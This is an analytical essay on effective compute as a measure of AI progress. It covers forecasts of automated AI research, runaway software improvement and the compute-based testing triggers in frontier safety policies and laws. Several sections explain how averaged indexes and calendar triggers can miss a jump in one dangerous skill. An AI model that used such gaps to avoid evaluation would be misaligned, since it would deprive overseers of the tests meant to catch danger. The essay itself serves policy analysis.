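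A horizon measured on software tasks does not apply to other work either. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At one doubling every seven months, that gap would take three to four years to close. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more and a more capable model may fail in ways that take longer to fix.

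### Other ways to set the milestone

The AI Futures Project has since added two alternatives to time horizon: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

In a simple version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds only about four months. The method is more sensitive to today's uplift. If that is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, the wait is about 44 months.

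With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. But he estimated the parameters for all three himself, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The update also displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute, partly because the authors find the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". The change is mostly one of units, because the model calculates the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute.

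Kwa's own model does without time horizon altogether and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, $f$, depends only on effective compute:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\log(CS) - \log E_{\text{half}}]\big)$$

Here $C$ is compute, $S$ is software efficiency, $E_{\text{half}}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation spreads. Software efficiency then grows at the rate

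$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}.$$

$L$ is the number of human researchers. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so $L/(1-f)$ rises. The constants $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and compute. The higher $\beta$ is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates the last fraction of the work. The result depends most on $\beta$ and $v$. If AI can do 37.5% of research tasks at the start of 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, reaching 99% takes a 2,100-fold rise in effective compute at the fast end of his range for $v$ and a 2-billion-fold rise at the slow end. At his starting rates of 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute, the smaller rise would take about 3 years and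 the larger more than 8.

Dropping time horizon removes one doubtful step from the forecast, but the forecast still depends on converting effective compute into a share of real work. Kwa names this conversion and the measurement of algorithmic progress as the two main uncertainties.

### If compute grows more slowly

Some forecasts need to know how much of past progress came from compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what happens to the time horizon if spending on chips stops growing so fast. They assume that the horizon, $Y$, depends only on effective compute, and that software progress depends on the compute used for experiments, $E$:

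$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

$A$ is the compute multiplier, $C$ is training compute, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constants. In the long run, $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $E$, in logarithmic terms. If training and experiments take fixed shares of total compute, then

$$\text{growth of horizon} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of compute},$$

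where $\gamma$ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. The estimate for $\gamma$ is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, because a slowdown also reduces the number of experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the forecast for a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the forecast is seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Higher milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown.

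To test the theory, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope relating compute to horizon explained about 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided. This is encouraging for effective compute because equal slopes mean that one recipe's advantage over the other is the same at every scale. But the evidence covers only two families, and the researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores.

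The slope also seems to flatten slightly among the largest models. Allowing for this lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. The forecast that there will be a delay is therefore much more secure than the estimate of its length.

Including human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The more important assumption is that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out runaway progress driven by software alone.

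### Automated researchers and runaway improvement

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen without that assumption. Once AI can do AI research, better software could produce more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software again. If each round is faster than the last, progress keeps accelerating even if the number of chips stays fixed.

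The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, $r$. When the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of $2^r$. Doubling efficiency therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much total effort. If AI does all the research and its output is proportional to efficiency, the work also proceeds twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling then takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

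times as long as the one before. With $r$ at 2, that is about 0.71, so progress accelerates. With $r$ at 0.5, it is 2, so progress slows down. The threshold is 1.

Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. A faster measured rate of software progress therefore raises $r$. But if part of the measured gain came from using old ideas in bigger training runs, that part would disappear when compute is fixed. Suppose total research effort has tripled each year:

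| Yearly software gain | Share of it that needs growing training runs | $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | None | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| 3-fold | Half | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 10-fold | Half | 1.05 | 0.97 |

Previous estimates of $r$ fell on both sides of 1, and Ho notes in his Epoch AI essay that they relied on a yearly gain of about threefold. His best guess is tenfold, which would make a runaway much more likely. But he also thinks those estimates give research too much credit, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain since LSTMs to two changes whose value grows with scale. Overall, Ho now thinks a runaway is less likely than he did before, though he would still put the chance of something like a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year at about 15%.

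A share of one half is plausible but poorly established. It is close to what Gundlach and colleagues' first set of figures implies. Ho notes that better data may depend less on scale, so automated researchers might avoid the bottleneck by building better training tasks.

The AI Futures Model uses the narrower condition that improvements in research taste alone must make progress accelerate after full automation. In the median case they do not, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. The August 2026 update also accounts for developers having to train a new model before they benefit from better software, which reduces the chance of a very fast runaway.

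Uneven abilities also make a runaway harder. In Kwa's model, automating a share $f$ of research tasks speeds up the work by a factor of at most $1/(1-f)$. If AI does 90% of the tasks instantly but people must do the rest, research goes at most ten times as fast. An average across all research skills could keep rising as AI gets better at the tasks it already does, without changing that limit.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also consider an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads fast enough. A single index of capability cannot settle whether automation would spread that fast to the hardest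 tasks.

### A new paradigm

A new way of building AI might be so different that comparing it with today's methods makes little sense. If each doubling of compute under the new method brought as much improvement as a thousandfold increase does now, the new method's advantage over current ones would grow very quickly with scale.

Suppose also that the new method can match a current model with a tenth of the compute. To match the new method at the original budget, the current recipe would need about 10 billion times as much compute, because each doubling of the new method's compute is worth a 1,000-fold increase in the current recipe's. If the current recipe's performance has a ceiling below that of the new method at this budget, no amount of compute would be enough.

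These figures would not give a reliable estimate of the returns to research. If the discovery took one doubling of total research effort, $r$ would be about 3.3 using the tenfold figure and 33 using the other. We also can't tell from either figure whether the next discovery will be easier or harder than this one.

The AI Futures Model defines effective compute by today's training process, so the larger figure applies. A forecaster can avoid using effective compute by expressing progress in years at the average pace of, for example, 2020 to 2025. A claim of ten years' progress in one year is meaningful even if no amount of compute could have produced the same result with the old training process. But the forecaster still needs a way to decide how much capability a typical year added.

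### Whether data would run out

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) argues that a shortage of data would only slow an intelligence explosion, though many people expect it to prevent one. Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments, so an intelligence explosion would not need a growing supply of text.

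Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers currently improve it by selecting good human writing, paying experts for demonstrations and building training tasks from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better data than any that exists, which takes more effort. Forethought thinks this is feasible, since a difficult problem is often easier to set and check than to solve.

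New methods also start with little written about them. Current models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, it may understand the new method less well than the Transformer. It could generate many examples to learn from, but this would take time and compute.

Forethought replies that both problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 12, 8.4 and 5.9 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12.6 and 8.8 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

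This argument works only if the handicap stays constant. If every improvement needs 50% more effort, $r$ does not change. But if each doubling of effort improves data less than the last, $r$ falls, possibly below 1. This matters because much of the measured software gain may come from better data, as Forethought acknowledges. However, developers in many areas already use data close to the best that people can produce, and progress there has not obviously slowed, which supports the argument.

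Forethought is less confident about two related issues. It accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also says that if gains depend on larger training runs, this might halve $r$ and could very plausibly block a runaway, but it counts this as a shortage of compute.

### When a steady link is enough

Defenders of these forecasts can reply that effective compute is only an intermediate step. The forecast depends on a steady relationship between the index and the milestone, and errors in the units cancel out. Suppose an Automated Coder is as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 was beyond GPT-4. If progress continues at the same pace, it arrives 2.4 years after GPT-5, whether the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 10,000 times as much compute or 520 times as much.

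This is a strong defence when the future resembles the past. It holds even if gains differ across tasks, as long as developers keep dividing their efforts in much the same way. A forecast of programming ability based on years of programming results can therefore stay accurate despite uneven progress, at least for the next few doublings.

The errors stop cancelling when the growth of one input changes. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold a year and a milestone is 10,000-fold away. At that rate, reaching the milestone takes 3.6 years. If compute then stops growing but software continues at its old pace, the wait is 5.7 years if software contributed a factor of 5 to the yearly growth, and 8.4 years if it contributed a factor of 3. The wait is longer still if software progress also needs more compute for experiments. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a compute slowdown would cause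 a delay, but needs the true software multiplier to say how long.

Forecasts for broad milestones are more fragile because they depend on the slowest necessary skill. Suppose better recipes have the same effect as multiplying compute by ten each year for programming but only by two for research taste, and each skill needs a 10,000-fold gain. A forecast based on the geometric mean of the two rates would have AI mastering both in about six years, but it would master programming after four years and research taste after thirteen.

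The AI Futures Project makes a similar distinction, describing its conversion from AI research ability to general ability as very rough. Its forecast for an Automated Coder depends mainly on evidence about coding, but its dates for AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything depend on many skills for which it has no comparable trend.

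## What safety policies lose without a single index

A forecast can be a range of dates, but a safety rule has to give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company must test its new model. AI companies have used effective compute to set two thresholds for such rules. The first is how much a model must change before it needs new tests, and the second is a pace of progress that would be dangerous in itself.

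Both lines come from voluntary policies on severe risks. Twelve companies had published such policies by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three to adopt one, and all three wrote effective compute into theirs.

### When to test again

Thorough testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, takes a specialist team weeks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, therefore began with a quicker check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. A model qualified if automated tests in risky subjects showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up.

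Anthropic defined a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". It planned to measure this during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets in subjects such as coding and science, but called the measurement an open research question. It tracked improvements made after pretraining by calendar time because it had no way to convert them into the same unit.

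The baseline was the last fully tested model, which might be older than the last released one, so small increases added up. Three releases that each raised effective compute 1.6-fold would together pass the fourfold threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI did not define effective compute. A breakthrough should raise it anyway, so the second condition seems meant to cover breakthroughs that the measure misses.

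In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. To leave a safety margin, it planned warning tests that a model would pass while still a factor of six, or three months of fine-tuning, away from a dangerous level.

Anthropic's first safety policy had a sixfold margin too. In a review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one subject were not designed to establish the margin, because nobody could yet predict precisely enough how abilities would grow with scale. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024.

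| Policy | Rise in effective compute | Time limit | Months to reach that rise at the average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2-fold | None fixed | 3.4 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4-fold | 6 months | 6.7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months | 8.7 |

The last column uses Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024, when training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, for a combined growth of about 12-fold a year. This figure excludes post-training, which the time limits were meant to cover. At that pace, the time limits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would usually run out before a model reached the compute trigger. The compute triggers mattered mainly for sudden jumps, such as a much larger pretrained model arriving two months after the last tests.

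### One run, two answers

Suppose a company must test a new model if its effective compute is at least four times that of the last model it fully tested. The company trains a new model with 1.5 times the compute of that earlier one, using a new recipe. The recipe's multiplier is 1.5 when the company matches models on loss and 4 when it matches them on coding. Effective compute is therefore 2.25 times as high (1.5 × 1.5) using the loss multiplier, so the company doesn't have to test, but 6 times as high (1.5 × 4) using the coding multiplier, so it does.

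OpenAI's trigger, a twofold increase, would have required tests on either figure. Google DeepMind's, a sixfold increase, would have been met only on the coding figure, and barely.

With a weighted mix of subjects, like the one Anthropic planned, the result depends on how much weight each subject gets. If the company takes a weighted geometric mean of the two multipliers, the run passes the fourfold mark only when coding gets more than about 59% of the weight.

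A mix of skills can also hide a large gain in the one that matters. Suppose a recipe includes many more virology papers, so its multiplier is 8 on virology and 1.2 on everything else, and virology has a tenth of the weight. With 1.5 times the compute, effective compute rises 12-fold for virology but only about 2.2-fold on average, so no test is triggered.

Anthropic also used the index to decide when to stop training. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would not train another with "comparable or greater capabilities", which it defined as 1x or more in effective compute. This rule depends only on which of the two models ranks higher, but uneven gains can reverse that ranking for particular skills. Training would continue if the new model had reached only 0.9x on the weighted mix, even if it was already better at the biology that made the first model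 dangerous.

An index tracked during pretraining would not measure gains from post-training, such as the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training. Under version 2.2, the company would have tested a model with such a gain only after six months, or earlier if the officer in charge of the policy asked.

A rule that requires testing once effective compute has risen fourfold cannot be applied when the multiplier is undefined. A sensible policy would require a test in that case, since an ability the baseline could never reach is a better reason to test than a fourfold gain in an existing one.

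### A dangerous pace

Anthropic also used the index to define a threshold called AI R&D-5, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. A model would have reached it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose, or looked set to rise, by two years' worth of average progress in one year. The company would then have needed security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing the model.

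To get the average, Anthropic multiplied the 4.2 for compute by the 2.8 for algorithms and then by 3 for post-training, a figure it called an informal estimate. The product is about 35 a year. Two years at that rate is 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

Squaring magnifies any error in the average. The 2.8 comes from Epoch AI's study of language models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. With the other two factors unchanged, the yearly average could be from 23 to 80, and the alarm from about 510 to 6,400.

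The alarm is less sensitive to this uncertainty than the range suggests, because the number of years of normal progress in a 1,000-fold rise depends on the logarithm of the average yearly growth. The rise equals about 2.2 years of normal progress if the true average is 23-fold a year, and 1.6 years if it is 80-fold. A company that set its alarm at 1,000 might therefore sound it somewhat early or late, but it would not mistake an ordinary year for one with twice the normal progress, so long as it measured the new year in the same way as the old ones.

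A bigger weakness is that the total does not distinguish between causes of growth. If the largest training run grew 120-fold in one year, and algorithms and post-training improved at their normal rates, the product of the three gains would pass 1,000 without any contribution from automated research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the idea of two years' progress in one year but dropped the figures of 35 and 1,000. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, treats the threshold as met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" runs at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The 120-fold jump would not meet the second condition, because Anthropic would attribute it to compute.

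Effective compute remains in version 3.4 only as an illustration. A note explains that if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", then doubling the rate would mean roughly an 81-fold scaleup in a year.

The policy still needs a unit of progress after removing this one. Showing that progress has doubled requires measuring aggregate capability on a scale where equal steps mean equal progress, and Lewis argues that no existing measure provides one. Suppose that in a normal year an index of many benchmarks rises by 10 points and the time horizon doubles three times. If the next year brings 15 points and six doublings, progress has sped up by half on the first measure and doubled on the second. Version 3.4 does not specify which measure to use.

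Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2026 it had to clarify that the threshold meant doubling the pace of progress, since readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

OpenAI's thresholds changed in a similar direction. In 2023, one of its examples of a critical level of autonomy was a model that could find and confirm a twofold gain in compute efficiency on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines the critical level for self-improvement as either a superhuman research agent or a speed-up measured in elapsed time. For the speed-up to qualify, a generation's improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, must take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace must last for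 several months.

Elapsed time is easier to measure than a compute multiplier, but someone still has to judge whether a new model improves on its predecessor as much as o3 improved on o1. Judges will disagree about a model that gains a lot in coding and little elsewhere.

### After the fourfold trigger

Anthropic has replaced the fourfold trigger with a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also analyses a model's risks separately when it releases one that is "significantly more capable" than any it has already covered. For a model in internal use, it does this within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic can therefore respond to a jump in one dangerous skill that an average would hide, but outsiders have no figure to check the company against.

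OpenAI's 2025 framework organises testing around deployments and also includes tests during development. One reason OpenAI gives is that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", which lets the company release better models more often. OpenAI therefore wants automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to validate them.

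Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times. Version 2.0, from February 2025, relies on alert thresholds in its tests to flag a model for a response. The latest, version 3.1 from April 2026, still centres on lists of dangerous capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version, criticises it for still depending on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

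None of this is a public rejection of effective compute. Anthropic (2026) did not discuss the fourfold trigger when it explained its rewrite. It complained that preset capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. OpenAI's remark about reasoning is more relevant to the problem with the index, because it describes gains that training compute does not reflect.

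### Raw compute in law

Legislators have mostly chosen a simpler measure, the raw compute used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, applies above 10^26 FLOP.

Neither threshold changes automatically when training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a developer will need about two years to match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^25 FLOP. If it falls tenfold a year, the developer will need one year. Both laws allow for this to some extent. The European Commission may change its threshold in response to algorithmic improvements, and may designate a model below it. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year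 from 2027.

A raw count also needs rules about what to include. The AI Act's preamble lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training text. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above SB 53's threshold, but the developer reaches it only if the compute used to generate the text counts.

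Distillation raises the question of whose compute to count, and neither text mentions it by name. A teacher model's answers are a form of synthetic data, so the European total plausibly includes the compute that produced them, but the preamble does not mention the teacher's own training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, since amended, explicitly also covered models distilled from a covered model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

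A training-compute threshold can also miss large gains when one company modifies another's model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, the second company generally takes on a provider's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Reasoning training that used 20% of the original compute would fall below that threshold, even if it brought a tenfold gain in effective compute.

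### Cheap triggers and better ones

Despite these gaps, raw compute has a practical advantage that is hard to replace. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before the run starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. Neither needs a baseline. Loss becomes available during pretraining, while scores on difficult tasks may mean little until post-training is finished. The earliest measures are therefore the least informative about danger, and a rule based on the best evidence may take effect after employees are already using the model.

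This is a good argument for a crude trigger that only starts an investigation. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends raw compute as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. The argument is much weaker for treating models below the threshold as safe, because a small model with a better training recipe or a strong teacher can have the same abilities as a large one.

A miss is also worse than a false alarm. A false alarm uses up staff time, and Anthropic hoped to finish its tests and make the resulting decision within about a month. A miss leaves a dangerous model without the right safeguards until someone checks it. This is a reason to set the trigger low, as OpenAI did with its factor of two.

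Testing by the calendar needs no index at all, and it eventually catches gains of every kind, including those from scaffolds and longer reasoning at run time. Its weakness is that the same interval covers more progress when progress speeds up:

| Time between tests | Rise at 35-fold a year | Rise at double that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 6 months | 5.9-fold | 35-fold |

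At the pace that Anthropic's old threshold was meant to detect, a model could gain a whole normal year's progress between two six-monthly tests.

Shorter intervals can lead to worse tests. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality. One round finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the resulting risk low, but a hurried test can reassure people without good reason.

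A third approach is to track each dangerous skill separately and run full tests when any one of them jumps. OpenAI's 2023 framework applied this approach to safeguards, tying them to the level of risk in each category because abilities in different subjects can improve at different rates. In the virology example, separate tracking would catch the 12-fold rise that the average hid.

However, using more measures produces more false alarms. Suppose effective compute has actually risen 2.25-fold in every subject, and each measurement is typically off by about 35% in either direction. A single measurement then has about a 3% chance of wrongly passing the fourfold mark. With ten independent measurements, the chance that at least one does is about 24%. That false-alarm rate seems acceptable for a company that can finish its tests in a month.

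These approaches work better together. A rise in raw compute can prompt the company to examine large runs before they finish, separate tests can detect uneven gains, and a time limit can catch whatever both have missed. Shortening the time limit when progress speeds up also avoids the problem in the table, but then the company needs some measure of how fast progress is.

The harder problem is that a trigger only determines when a company tests its models, and the tests may be inconclusive. Anthropic says its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.
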